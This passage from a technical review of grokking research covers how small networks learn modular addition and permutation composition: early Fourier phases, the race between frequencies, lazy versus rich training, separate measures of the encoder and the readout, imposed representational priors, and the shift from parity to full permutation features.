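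Each neuron in such a network has three curves of weights, one over the values of the first number, one over those of the second, and one over the candidate answers. Swaroop kept only a frequency and three phases (the positions of the waves' peaks) from each neuron. A new network then used perfect waves with those frequencies and phases. Its input weights were square waves, which jump between +1 and −1, because the finished networks' input weights had nearly this shape. Its output weights were cosine waves.

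Without further training, the new network answered 85.2 per cent of the held-out pairs correctly. With cosine waves in both layers, it answered 81.0 per cent of them correctly.

Swaroop repeated the experiment on networks whose training sets contained wrong answers. The table gives test accuracy for the networks themselves and for the versions rebuilt from ideal waves:

| Wrong training answers | Network after memorising | Rebuilt | Network at the end of training | Rebuilt |
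|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 85.2% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 84.0% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 0.04% | 78.0% | 5.2% | 98.5% |
| 30% | 0.10% | 67.6% | 0.40% | 95.8% |

When 30 per cent of the answers in the training data were wrong, the networks never generalised, yet their final weights contained nearly everything needed for addition. So finding an early feature doesn't show that a network will grok, because the feature can remain in the weights throughout training without ever determining the network's answers.

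The rebuilt networks work because of a relation between the phases. Suppose a neuron has frequency 1, its weights for the first number peak at 10, and its weights for the second peak at 20. The neuron is most active for the pair 10 + 20, so its output weights should peak at the candidate 30. Writing the phases as angles, and ignoring full turns, the general rule is

$$\phi_{\text{out}} = \phi_a + \phi_b$$

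Among the neurons with a clear wave in the finished networks, the two sides of this equation had a correlation of 0.999.

A single neuron can add only crudely because its output weights peak at the same candidate answer for every input. But neurons with different phases peak at different candidates, and those that peak near the right answer are on average the most active. Swaroop proved that with enough neurons, the right answer gets the highest total score. Networks built from scratch, with random phases that obeyed the rule, scored 7 per cent with 16 neurons, 44 per cent with 64 and 98.5 per cent with 256.

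### How much the ideal waves supply

Perfect waves can add without any training, so Swaroop tested whether the checkpoint contributed anything by applying the same procedure to random weights. The rebuilt network got about one answer in 97 right, which is chance. Waves with unrelated phases cannot add, so the coordination between the phases must have come from training.

However, the procedure also makes all waves equally large, deletes the weaker frequencies and drops each neuron's bias, a constant added to its weighted sum. When Swaroop kept the network's learned wave sizes and biases, accuracy at the memorisation checkpoint fell from 85 to 55 per cent. The same change made almost no difference to finished networks.

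It also gives all three curves of a neuron the same strongest frequency. In three starting points examined more closely, the curves shared a strongest frequency in only 16 per cent of neurons after memorisation. Chance would give less than 0.1 per cent, but the figure in finished networks is about 95 per cent.

The waves were also too faint for the usual measures to detect. Random weights score 2 to 3 on Swaroop's measure of how periodic a neuron is, and the memorising networks averaged 2.57. No neuron reached 7.5, the threshold that about 233 of the 256 neurons passed by the end of training.

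Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. The evidence supports this for the phases, but the equal sizes and shared frequencies were still mostly missing, and training had to produce them before the network itself could add.

The result is not specific to ReLU. With two smoother versions of it, GELU and SiLU, the rebuilt networks scored 88 and 78 per cent after memorisation, and with neurons that square their input they scored 100 per cent. With tanh, an S-shaped function, the score stayed at chance. But the procedure also failed on *finished* tanh networks, even though the original networks scored 99.6 per cent. Their phases follow the rule only up to half a turn, so the procedure tested for an algorithm they don't use. Failure to extract an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that a network has none.

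All of these experiments used one task and networks with a single hidden layer. They also do not show whether a neuron keeps the frequency it had after memorising. Finding out would require following each neuron through training.

### The race between frequencies

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, Jianliang He and colleagues tracked the weights through training, mostly in networks with 512 neurons that learned addition modulo 23. A neuron's random starting weights contain all 11 possible frequencies in different amounts. By the end of training, one frequency dominates. The process that selects it also explains why phases can be aligned while the waves' amplitudes are still small.

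These networks use the same weights for both numbers, so the phase rule becomes ψ = 2φ, where φ is the input phase and ψ the output phase. For each frequency in a neuron, let α be its size in the input weights, β its size in the output weights, and D = 2φ − ψ the misalignment, or how far the phases are from obeying the rule. Early in training, these quantities change approximately as follows:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

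$$\frac{dD}{dt} \approx -p\left(4\beta - \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D$$

In the first two equations, a frequency grows fastest when it is already large and its phases are aligned. If D is more than a quarter turn, the cosine is negative and the frequency shrinks at first. In the third equation, the phases turn towards alignment, and they turn faster when the frequency is larger.

The equation for each frequency does not contain the size of any other frequency. He and colleagues call this competition, although the winning frequency outgrows the others without suppressing them.

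A small initial lead is enough for one frequency to dominate. If two frequencies have aligned phases and α² = 2β², a balance that the equations preserve, each grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size. If one starts 10 per cent larger, then by the time the smaller has grown tenfold, the larger has grown a hundredfold, and the ratio of their sizes has risen from 1.1 to 11. He and colleagues prove that when all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment dominates with high probability.

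The equations also imply that the phases align before the waves become large. For a frequency that starts with α = β and its phases a quarter turn out of alignment, the output wave grows less than fourfold while the misalignment falls to about half a degree. This matches what Swaroop found in networks that had just finished memorising. The match is only qualitative, because the theory assumes very small starting weights, neurons that square their input, and training on the whole table, whereas most of Swaroop's networks used ReLU and all were trained on 30 per cent of the table.

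He and colleagues justify the use of squaring by changing the activation function of a trained ReLU network. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when they replaced ReLU with the square or the absolute value, but fell to about 4 per cent, which is chance, with the cube. The solution needs an activation function with an even part, meaning a part that treats positive and negative inputs alike, and ReLU has one. However, ReLU makes the waves less pure, because a neuron that starts with a single frequency also acquires small amounts of three and five times that frequency in its input weights, the same extra components that turn a cosine wave into a square one.

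He and colleagues also trained a network on only 75 per cent of the table, with weight decay. At the end of memorisation, around step 2,200, most of the neurons they plotted had one leading frequency and noticeable amounts of others. They call this a perturbed Fourier solution. It fitted the training set but failed on pairs that were missing from that set in both orders.

Weight decay then removed the losing frequencies while the leading one continued to grow, and test loss dropped sharply. After about step 10,000, with training loss near zero, weight decay dominated and test accuracy rose slowly towards 100 per cent. The weights as a whole were still growing when test loss fell, unlike in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, so weight decay can remove some components without the total shrinking.

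Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, found the same separation between frequencies without assuming in advance that waves matter. If the first number is fixed at x, the table pairs every second number y with the answer y + x, which is a shift by x. Fourier waves are the patterns that every such shift leaves unchanged except for the position of their peaks, so the full table gives each frequency an independent equation. Missing entries and wrong answers disturb this separation, and the expected disturbance grows with their number. This fits the mixed solution that He and colleagues found on an incomplete table.

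In their analysis, weight decay also shrinks a whole neuron unless one of its frequencies starts out large enough and well enough aligned. While a neuron's weights are small, they shrink in proportion to their size but grow in proportion to a product of two weights, which is smaller still. In a network of 2,000 neurons, most shrank towards zero, and those that grew had one dominant frequency.

Wang and colleagues tested the simplified equations by comparing them with real training on addition modulo 7, using 50 neurons and the same starting weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93 per cent of those. The test is modest, with so few neurons and only three possible frequencies, but it supports the claim that the starting weights largely determine which frequency becomes dominant in a neuron.

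### What the network memorises first

The networks of He and colleagues memorised some training pairs before others. In these networks, i + j and j + i produce identical activity because both numbers use the same weights, so a pair that is in the training set in both orders counts twice in the loss. By step 1,000, the network had learned these pairs, while its accuracy on training pairs present in only one order had fallen from chance level to zero. It memorised those pairs afterwards.

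At the end of memorisation, test accuracy was about 70 per cent. All of the correct answers were on pairs whose mirror image was in the training set, and roughly that share of test pairs should have one when 75 per cent of the table is available for training. The network got these pairs right because it uses the same weights for both numbers. Swaroop's networks, which have separate weights for the two numbers, got none of their test pairs right at the same stage.

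A score of zero is worse than guessing, and the table's structure probably explains it. Each answer occurs exactly once for each first number and once for each second number, so the correct answer to a held-out pair never appeared in training with either of its numbers. If the network raises the scores of answers that appeared in training with either number, it raises only wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues found evidence that early training works this way. During the first hundred epochs, loss fell faster on examples with random answers than on those with correct answers. Random answers repeat by chance, so several examples with the same first number can share an answer, and one adjustment of the weights lowers the loss on all of them. In a full table with 10 per cent random answers, a randomly labelled example shares its answer and one number with about two others on average. A correctly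 labelled example does so with only 0.2 others on average, all of them randomly labelled.

These associations between single numbers and answers also form early, alongside the faint Fourier waves. They are useless for addition, and weight decay later has to remove them.

### Neurons that settle on no frequency

Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved that gradient training on modular addition does not always drive a neuron to a single frequency. The proof applies to one ReLU neuron trained on the full table without weight decay, for any prime modulus of at least 5.

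Memana initialises the neuron to be active only for the pair 0 + 0, where it lowers the score of the correct answer, 0. Training reduces the neuron's activity on that pair to zero, after which the neuron is inactive for every input and its weights stop changing. Each of its three curves is flat except at one point, so it contains every frequency in equal amounts. Modulo 113, each of the 56 frequencies would have 1.8 per cent of the total.

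An appendix, which the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana edited, gives a second case in which the neuron stays active. The neuron memorises a single entry of the table, and its weights grow without limit, again with equal amounts of every frequency. Excluded loss relies on this even spread.

Both outcomes have a positive probability under random starting weights. The proof gives no estimate of that probability, but it is probably very small for a large modulus, because a typical random neuron is active for about half of the table.

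The counterexample limits the claim that training on addition is enough to give every neuron a single frequency. It does not affect the results for neurons that square their input, because it requires an activation function that is exactly flat over some range. It also does not cover Adam and similar optimisers, which most experiments on addition use, or the effect of weight decay on an unhelpful neuron. The proof concerns a single neuron, which cannot learn the whole table, so it does not directly show whether wide networks find the Fourier solution.

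Wide networks contain a minority of neurons without a clear frequency. Swaroop's fully trained networks had roughly 23 of them out of 256. Setting their outputs to zero changed test accuracy by only 0.0004 on average, so the networks could still add without them.

### Whether the final frequencies are new

A network can still change its set of frequencies as some groups of neurons grow and others fade. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* provides a complete history of one such set. It is a collection of checkpoints, saved every 100 epochs, from a transformer much like that of Nanda and colleagues, again for addition modulo 113. The network reached 99 per cent training accuracy at epoch 136 and 90 per cent test accuracy at epoch 10,017. It ended with four frequencies:

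| | Frequency 34 | Frequency 21 | Frequency 44 | Frequency 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean circle from epoch | 4,100 | 8,400 | 9,600 | 10,300 |
| Share of embedding at epoch 1,000 | 4.7% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Share at epoch 10,017 | 14.4% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 8.5% |
| Share at the end of training | 20.2% | 27.2% | 27.1% | 17.3% |

A circle counts as clean when at least 90 per cent of the variation in the plane that best shows its frequency is at that frequency. Random weights give about 50 per cent. Early in training, all four circles fell below that level before becoming more ordered.

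Frequency 34 was clean less than halfway to generalisation, while frequency 26 became clean only after test accuracy had passed 90 per cent. All four frequencies, including 26, were present before they became clean. At epoch 1,000, each already had more than the 1.8 per cent share that an even split among 56 frequencies would give it.

Some early frequencies did not last. Frequency 6's share rose to 2.8 per cent by epoch 9,000 and fell to 0.1 per cent by epoch 15,000. The rest of the embedding would have had to grow nearly thirtyfold to cause that fall alone, so frequency 6 itself must have shrunk. Frequency 25 reached 7 per cent at epoch 12,000, after the network had generalised, and then disappeared. The set of frequencies did not change from epoch 15,000 to the end of training at epoch 40,000.

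575-lab had trained the same network earlier with identical settings, starting weights and training pairs, and that run kept frequency 6 along with the same four others, so frequency 6 was not necessarily unsuitable. The lab attributes the difference to tiny rounding errors on the graphics processor that grew over 40,000 steps, and concludes that the starting point does not determine the final frequencies.

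That is true of the exact set, but the earlier run's five frequencies included all four from the later run. If the five had been drawn at random, the chance of this would have been about one in 73,000. The shared starting weights and training pairs evidently favoured those four strongly and left only borderline cases, such as frequency 6, to chance.

The network's choice of frequencies appears to be stored in the direction of its weights, meaning their relative proportions. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) transplanted the direction and overall size of the weights between independently trained networks. The frequencies in the embedding followed the network that supplied the direction, and transplanting size alone did not carry them over.

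In addition modulo a prime, the final features are mostly early ones that training has sharpened. Their phases are largely in place when memorisation ends, and the rest of training enlarges some waves and removes others. Only by the end are the features pure and in control of the network's answers. Each frequency can already distinguish all the numbers, so this selection is not evidence that a cruder feature gives way to a more expressive one.

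## The encoder and the readout learn at different speeds

The faint Fourier waves in memorising networks are hard to reconcile with an influential explanation of grokking, in which a network's features barely change until late in training. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that a network first fits its training examples using roughly its initial features, and generalises only after learning better ones. Researchers later measured the encoder and the readout separately and found that the encoder improves from early in training, though slowly.

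### Lazy and rich training

Training is lazy when a network fits its data with almost no change in its features, and rich when the features change substantially. Lazy training is possible because tiny changes to very many weights can add up to a large change in the output. While the changes stay that small, the output depends on the weights almost linearly:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w - w_0)$$

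Here w₀ is the vector of starting weights, and the gradient ∇f measures how strongly each weight affects the output for input x. In lazy training these gradients stay fixed and serve as the network's features.

The neural tangent kernel compares the gradients of two inputs:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(w,x)\cdot\nabla_w f(w,x')$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output for another. If the kernel never changes, the network can generalize from one example only to inputs it already treated as similar before training. For modular addition with one-hot inputs, an untrained network treats two pairs as similar if they have the same first number or the same second number. Two different pairs that share a number in this way never have the same sum, so the initial similarities help little with the task.

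According to Kumar and colleagues, a delay arises when the initial kernel is poorly suited to the task, the network starts in the lazy regime, and the training set is large enough to make generalisation possible but not so large that fitting it already means learning the rule.

Their main example is a network that receives D numbers and has to output half the square of one weighted sum of them. The number of examples it needs is proportional to D² with its initial kernel, but only to D if it can learn features. For D = 100, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples versus 100. With a number of examples between these two, the network can generalise only by changing its features, and if it does so late, it groks. It grokked in their experiments without weight decay, and its weights grew during training.

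Kumar and colleagues controlled how lazy the training was by multiplying the network's output by a constant, α. With a large α, the network can fit the data with smaller changes to its weights, so its features change less. Raising α lengthened the grokking delay, and lowering it removed the delay. A better match between the initial kernel and the task also shortened the delay, but networks with a worse match ended with lower test loss because they had to learn features.

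Kumar and colleagues found the same effect of α in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used for modular addition. The delay was almost invisible at α = 0.15 and grew as they raised α to 0.5. *Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model*, a follow-up by Bordelon, Kumar and colleagues, derives a formula for the gap between training and test loss in the simpler network. Later theories, including the three-stage one in *Li_2*, also have a lazy stage.

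These experiments are good evidence that the speed of feature learning affects the delay, but they do not show that features stay unchanged until the delay ends, as a strict reading of the account claims. If features did stay unchanged, the kernel should remain close to its initial state until test performance improves. Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024), in *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, found that in image classification the kernel moved well away from its initial state before test performance rose.

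A kernel can change without becoming more useful, though, so the distance it has moved is a poor measure of whether the network has learned anything useful. Bautiste, Bachmann and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Learning Dynamics Under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, followed the kernel's leading eigenfunctions, which are the patterns across inputs that a network with that kernel learns fastest. While the network was overfitting, these patterns were spurious. Later they lined up with the input positions that determine the parity, and the network generalised.

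### Measuring the two parts separately

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, split the network at its last linear layer:

$$f(x) = W\,\phi(x)$$

φ is the encoder and W is the readout. The paper's measures need only the hidden activations and the correct answers, so they also apply to tasks whose algorithm nobody knows.

The first measure is the critical dimension. Chou and colleagues treat the activations for all inputs with the same answer as a cloud of points, project the clouds onto a random subspace, and check whether a flat boundary can still separate them. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of subspace dimensions at which a flat boundary separates the clouds at least half the time. A lower value means the answers are easier to tell apart.

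Suppose two clouds of points lie in a plane with their centres 4 units apart horizontally, and each has a horizontal standard deviation of 1. The best readout uses only the horizontal direction and classifies 97.7 per cent of points correctly, however tall the clouds are. A readout tilted by 45° does just as well when the vertical standard deviation is 0.1, but gets only 65 per cent right when the vertical standard deviation is 5. The best accuracy is the same in both cases, but the critical dimension is higher for the tall clouds because fewer directions separate them.

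The second measure is the linear-probe gap, which is how much higher a linear probe scores than the network on test examples. The probe is a fresh readout fitted to the frozen encoder, here with strong weight decay and on the network's training examples. A large gap means the encoder already contains information that the network's readout is not using well. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's fresh readout was a probe of this kind.

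The third measure, kernel-label alignment, compares two tables with a row and a column for every example. K holds the inner products of the examples' hidden activations, which is the neural tangent kernel of the last layer alone. Y has a 1 where two examples share an answer and a 0 elsewhere. After centring both tables, the alignment is

$$A = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,Y_{ij}}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert Y\rVert}$$

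The alignment is high when examples with the same answer have similar activations. In an idealised case with a frozen encoder, squared-error loss and a readout that starts from zero, the unnormalised alignment is proportional to how fast the loss initially falls. Chou and colleagues compute the alignment separately for training and test examples. If it is higher for the training examples, updates to the readout should help those examples more than the test examples.

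### A slow encoder and a biased readout

Chou and colleagues applied these measures to addition modulo 113, composition in S5 and three-bit parity among 40 bits. They trained a transformer and a simpler feed-forward network on each task, from three random starting points.

The critical dimension fell gradually throughout training. Here, generalisation starts when test accuracy first passes 5 per cent of its eventual maximum, or 60 per cent accuracy for parity. By then, between 20 and 80 per cent of the total fall had happened for training examples, and between 5 and 50 per cent for test examples, depending on the task and network. Representation learning was therefore already under way during the delay, contrary to the strict lazy account. At the bottom of the test range, however, 95 per cent of the fall came after test accuracy had begun to rise, which is fairly close to what that account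 predicts. The parity transformer is weak evidence either way, because it grokked from only one of its three starting points.

Before generalisation, the alignment was much higher for training examples than for test examples. In the S5 feed-forward network, the difference peaked around the time training accuracy reached 100 per cent, then shrank towards zero as the network grokked. Chou and colleagues conclude that the readout quickly fits the training set, and that test accuracy rises once the slower encoder has caught up.

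However, the alignment is computed from the hidden activations and the answers, without W, so it doesn't measure the readout directly. The difference shows that the *encoder* groups training examples by answer better than it groups test examples. A readout trained on these activations would probably favour the training set, but part of that bias is already present in the activations. The probe gap is a more direct test because it compares two readouts on the same encoder.

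Networks trained to learn without a delay had a much smaller difference in alignment. Some of these controls had far more data, which could reduce the difference by itself. For example, the S5 feed-forward network trained on 10,800 pairs instead of 6,000. The comparison is cleaner for the addition transformer, which used the same amount of data in both conditions but different output scales and learning rates.

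A simpler measure of the encoder gives similar results. In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) divides the average squared distance between the centres of the clouds by the average squared distance of points from their own cloud's centre, using only held-out inputs. On multiplication modulo 97, this ratio reached 2.5 times its step-3,000 value an average of 950 steps before test accuracy passed 95 per cent. The ratio reached this threshold first in all eight runs, which grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900.

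In Golwala's single S5 run, the ratio crossed its threshold at step 5,400, 14,800 steps before accuracy passed 95 per cent at step 20,200. A falling weight norm (the overall size of the weights) also gave a signal at step 7,600, so most of that lead was not specific to the representation. Some of the lead may also have been the time accuracy took to rise to 95 per cent.

The encoder improves more abruptly in some settings. Zheng and colleagues found that manifold capacity, which is inversely related to critical dimension, rose rapidly in their image classifiers at the same time as generalisation. There was no such sharp rise when generalisation came without a delay. Both studies found that features change before test accuracy does, but they differ on how much of the useful change happens early.

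### When the representation gets worse during the delay

A delay in test accuracy doesn't guarantee that useful features are forming. Chou and colleagues reanalysed a well-known 2022 example in which a network trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits appeared to grok. The setup multiplies the initial weights by a large factor (six in their reproduction) and uses only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images.

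During the delay, a linear probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so training was making the representation worse. The network's readout also had a much larger gap between training and test accuracy than the probe did. With ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay and both warning signs disappeared. Chou and colleagues call the original example spurious grokking because the late rise in test accuracy came from a poorly fitted readout on top of a damaged encoder.

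They also point out that the network reached only about 80 per cent test accuracy, while a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, can reach nearly 98 per cent on MNIST. The comparison is uneven if, as seems likely, the 98 per cent comes from the full training set. The measurements during training are stronger evidence. Kumar and colleagues had already eliminated the MNIST delay by changing α without changing the initial weights, which suggests that lazy training caused it. Lazy training may therefore explain the length of that delay, even though the delay is a poor model of what happens in modular addition.

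### Imposing structure on the hidden activations

If the delay lasts until the encoder has formed the right representation, giving the encoder that representation should shorten the delay. Howe (2026) tested this in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, using a one-layer transformer trained on 30 per cent of the table for addition modulo 97. A second loss pulls together the hidden activations of training examples in the same chosen group and pushes those of other examples away. Howe could therefore impose different structures with the same kind of loss by changing only the groups.

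Grouping pairs by their sum imposes the structure of the task. Grouping them by their difference imposes a related but wrong structure, since it puts (12, 5) and (20, 13) together even though their sums differ. A model can learn random groups of the same sizes only by memorising them.

A companion paper, Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, added two more structures. One groups each pair only with its swapped version, such as (12, 5) with (5, 12), which requires no knowledge of the answers. The other groups numbers by size in bands of ten, so that (12, 34) belongs with (17, 38). These bands follow a clear rule, and the groups are about as large as those based on sums. Each run had up to 50,000 epochs to generalise:

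| Imposed groups | Runs that generalised | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | |
| Same sum | 22 of 30 | 1.25× at the strongest setting |
| Same difference | 14 of 15 | None |
| Swapped pairs | 15 of 15 | 2.7× |
| Size bands | 1 of 15 | |
| Random | 0 of 20 | |
| Same sum, first 2,000 epochs only | 10 of 10 | 2.7× |

Differences probably do little harm because they need the same features as sums. A network can compute the cosine of A − B from the same cosines and sines that it uses for A + B, by changing one sign:

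$$\cos(A-B) = \cos A\cos B + \sin A\sin B$$

Chou and colleagues found a related effect when they froze encoders trained on addition and fitted probes for subtraction. The probes did better on encoders that had grokked than on encoders that had learned addition without a delay.

Size bands need different features. A band includes ten neighbouring numbers and excludes the rest. Building such a step from waves takes many frequencies, whereas a finished addition network typically uses only a few. Howe concludes that a network can generalise with an imposed structure if it can build that structure from the features the final algorithm needs.

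That argument depends mostly on the size bands. Random groups are a harsher test because the network has to memorise them as well as the training answers. At the strongest setting, the network didn't fit even the training set until between epochs 10,000 and 15,000. The bands avoid that problem, but they are the only structure tested that is both learnable and unrelated to the algorithm. One run with the bands still grokked, and several others had substantial test accuracy when training stopped, so the bands may only have delayed generalisation beyond 50,000 epochs rather than prevented it.

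In the last row of the table, Howe used the second loss to group examples by their sum for only 2,000 epochs early in training, 4 per cent of the maximum training time. All ten networks generalised, at a median of 2.7 times the speed of ordinary training from the same starting points. Keeping the second loss on throughout gave only 1.25 times the speed, and two of ten networks failed to generalise within the maximum training time.

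The timing of the second loss mattered less than its duration. Applying it later, from epoch 2,000 to 4,000, gave a speed-up of 2.1, and extending that window to epoch 10,000 reduced the speed-up to 1.9. The structure this loss creates early in training evidently still has effects after the loss is removed, but the network can also benefit from the loss later. The loss also enlarges the weights, which probably explains why applying it for longer helped less.

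### Does forming the representation end the delay?

The weight norm is the main rival explanation. Truong and colleagues developed a norm clamp, which rescales all the weights after every training step to keep their norm at a chosen value. Howe reports that, under the law they fitted, raising that value by a tenth of the norm at which the network normally generalises roughly doubles the time it takes to generalise.

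Grouping by sum raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. To separate the effect of the norm from that of the groups, Howe trained ordinary networks while forcing their norm to follow the same path. None of these 15 networks generalised. Their logits became so large that they assigned almost all the probability to the correct answer on every training example, which left very little loss to drive further learning. The increase in norm therefore can't explain why networks with the imposed groups generalised, and it actually hindered generalisation.

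It is less clear that the imposed structure explains the speed-ups. Clamping the norm at 45 while grouping by sum made networks generalise a median of 8.6 times faster than ordinary training. In the companion paper, ordinary training with the same clamp and no imposed groups was just as fast. At norms below about 35 to 40, clamping alone was faster than clamping with groups, because the second loss interfered. Howe therefore corrected the first paper's emphasis and credited the speed at the best setting to the clamp.

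The imposed groups did make training less sensitive to larger weights. Each increase of 10 in the clamped norm made ordinary training at least 31 times slower, but made training with the imposed groups only 1.22 times slower. There were just three runs at each value, but the difference is very large.

The experiments in Howe's first paper support the claim that changing the structure of the hidden activations can determine whether a network generalises within the available time. They don't establish the paper's broader conclusion that the delay is the time needed to form the right representation, because they don't show what sets the delay in ordinary training. Grouping by sum gives the encoder the training answers in a second form, so it could help a network even if something else normally delayed generalisation. It also didn't help reliably. At the two weaker settings, the median run was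 slower than ordinary training, and eight of the 30 runs didn't generalise, whereas every ordinary run did.

Howe also reports that features changed before generalisation in every run that generalised. This test was easy to pass, since a small rise in either of two measures was enough. Even if features do change first, that doesn't establish that they cause generalisation. Smaller weights could work by letting useful features form sooner, so the norm and the representation may be parts of one explanation. Clamping the norm doesn't show whether smaller weights have this effect.

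Transplants between networks show that the readout can also shorten the delay. Jia (2026), in *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, trained transformers on a + b modulo 113 and copied parts of them into fresh networks that had to learn 2a + b. Each copied part was rescaled to the size of the part it replaced. These are the average times that one-layer networks took to reach 90 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs:

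| Part copied | Steps |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 4,221 |
| Readout | 2,596 |
| Embedding and middle layers (the whole encoder) | 1,354 |
| Everything | 1,058 |

Only two of the 12 networks that received no copied weights generalized within 30,000 steps. Copying the whole encoder helped more than copying the readout, which fits the idea that the encoder learns more slowly. But copying only the readout still removed most of the delay, and networks given the readout generalized sooner than those given only the embedding.

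The change of task probably favours the readout. Both tasks have the same possible answers, so the readout can keep using the same circles, while the embedding has to supply the angle of 2a as well as that of b. With a copied readout, the encoder also has a fixed target, because it only has to produce activations that the readout can already decode. The encoder may still be slow, but its speed depends partly on the readout it is paired with.

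Jia's two-layer networks depended much more on the embedding. Copying everything except the embedding lowered average test accuracy over the first 5,000 steps by about 90 percentage points compared with copying the whole network. The part of the network that limits generalisation can therefore change with depth. Isolating the encoder's role would require controlling which features it can form, for example by restricting the embeddings to a chosen subspace, without adding a second loss or replacing the readout.

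## From the parity of a permutation to the whole permutation

The clearest case of a more expressive feature replacing an early one comes from networks that learn to compose permutations of five objects. These networks first learn whether the result is even or odd, and only much later which of the 120 permutations it is. Researchers have also restricted the embeddings of such networks to chosen subspaces. This tests what the encoder has to learn, and it doesn't require adding a second loss or copying in a readout.

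### Parity comes first

Chughtai and colleagues tracked the logit similarity of every irrep over 250,000 epochs. In their main network, the sign irrep appeared near epoch 250 and the standard irrep near epoch 50,000. By their progress measures, memorisation ended around epoch 2,000, and test loss dropped sharply between epochs 87,000 and 120,000. The network had therefore learned parity before it finished memorising, and the standard irrep was influencing the logits tens of thousands of epochs before the network generalised.

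Networks consistently learned the sign irrep first across 50 random starting points, then learned others in no strict order of dimension. Most ended up using two irreps, typically sign and standard. The two five-dimensional irreps and the other four-dimensional one, which is the standard irrep multiplied by the sign, appeared less often. The six-dimensional irrep never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn no irreps above four dimensions, the smallest size that distinguishes all the permutations, but some learned five-dimensional ones.

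S5 allows only one step up in expressiveness, from the sign irrep to a faithful irrep, which distinguishes every permutation. All of its irreps with more than one dimension are faithful, so the sign irrep is the only nontrivial one that maps different permutations to the same value.

The sign and standard irreps occupy perpendicular subspaces of the weights, so strengthening one never produces the other. In addition modulo a prime, by contrast, most of the final frequencies grow from faint early versions of themselves. In the finished S5 network, seven hidden neurons represented only parity, 119 represented only the standard irrep, and the remaining two never became active.

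### Why parity is not enough

Suppose a network receives only the parities of its two inputs. Each of the four parity combinations covers 60 × 60 = 3,600 input pairs. If both inputs are even, the answer is one of the 60 even permutations. Each of these is the answer to exactly 60 of the pairs, because for any first permutation exactly one second permutation produces it. The network has to give the same answer to all 3,600 pairs, so it can get at most 60 of them right. The same is true of the other three combinations, so accuracy over the whole table can't exceed 1/60, or about 1.7 per cent, no matter how large the network is or how long it trains.

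The loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer, has a similar limit. With no information, a network does best by giving each of the 120 permutations the same probability, for a loss of ln 120, or 4.79. With only the parity, it does best by dividing the probability equally among the 60 permutations that have that parity, for a loss of ln 60, or 4.09. Parity alone can therefore lower the loss by only ln 2, or 0.69.

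Learning parity makes even less difference on a plot of test accuracy, where it raises the score from 0.8 to 1.7 per cent, so a network that has learned parity completely can still appear to perform at chance.

The kernel of an irrep is the set of group elements to which it assigns the identity matrix. For the sign irrep, these are the 60 even permutations. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Sunjae Jeong and colleagues proved that, in general, if inputs reach a network only through irreps whose kernels have n elements in common, its accuracy on the group's table is at most 1/n.

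### What the finer feature consists of

Parity takes very few neurons to compute. If the parities of the inputs are written as s = +1 or −1, two ReLU neurons are enough:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s_a - s_b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(s_b - s_a) = 1 - s_a s_b$$

The sum is 0 if the parities match and 2 if they differ, so it gives the parity of the product. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found this circuit in networks trained on S5 (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024).

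The standard irrep needs more neurons. Its matrices rearrange five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space just as the permutations rearrange the five objects. Wu and colleagues found that a complete circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, interpret each pair as a statement of the form "object i is in position j". A neuron for that statement outputs zero whenever the statement is true of the product. If the neuron is active, the statement must be false, and the readout scores the 96 permutations that don't satisfy it higher than the 24 that do. The 25 statements together identify every permutation, so the network finds the answer by elimination.

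Stander and colleagues disagree with Chughtai and colleagues about whether this counts as matrix multiplication, and found no sign of it except for parity. Wu and colleagues argue that both groups described real properties of individual neurons and that the five points explain both descriptions. They tested their explanation by using it to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of 100 trained networks. The bound was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, while using only Stander and colleagues' account gave no useful bound for any of them. About half of the networks combine their neurons in a way that is still unclear. But on every account, the later neurons carry enough information to tell all 120 permutations apart.

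The number of points may also explain why networks learn the standard irrep more often than the other four-dimensional one. In the other irrep, odd permutations also flip each point to the opposite side, so a circuit needs ten points and 100 neurons, and the networks usually have 128 neurons. Wu and colleagues note that in the 50 runs by Chughtai and colleagues, how often each irrep appeared depended on its number of points rather than its dimension.

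### Kept but superseded

By the end of training, the main network of Chughtai and colleagues depended on the standard irrep for its answers. These are the losses after deleting each irrep from the hidden layer or from the logits:

| Deleted | From the hidden layer | From the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00000238 | 0.00000238 |
| Sign irrep | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |
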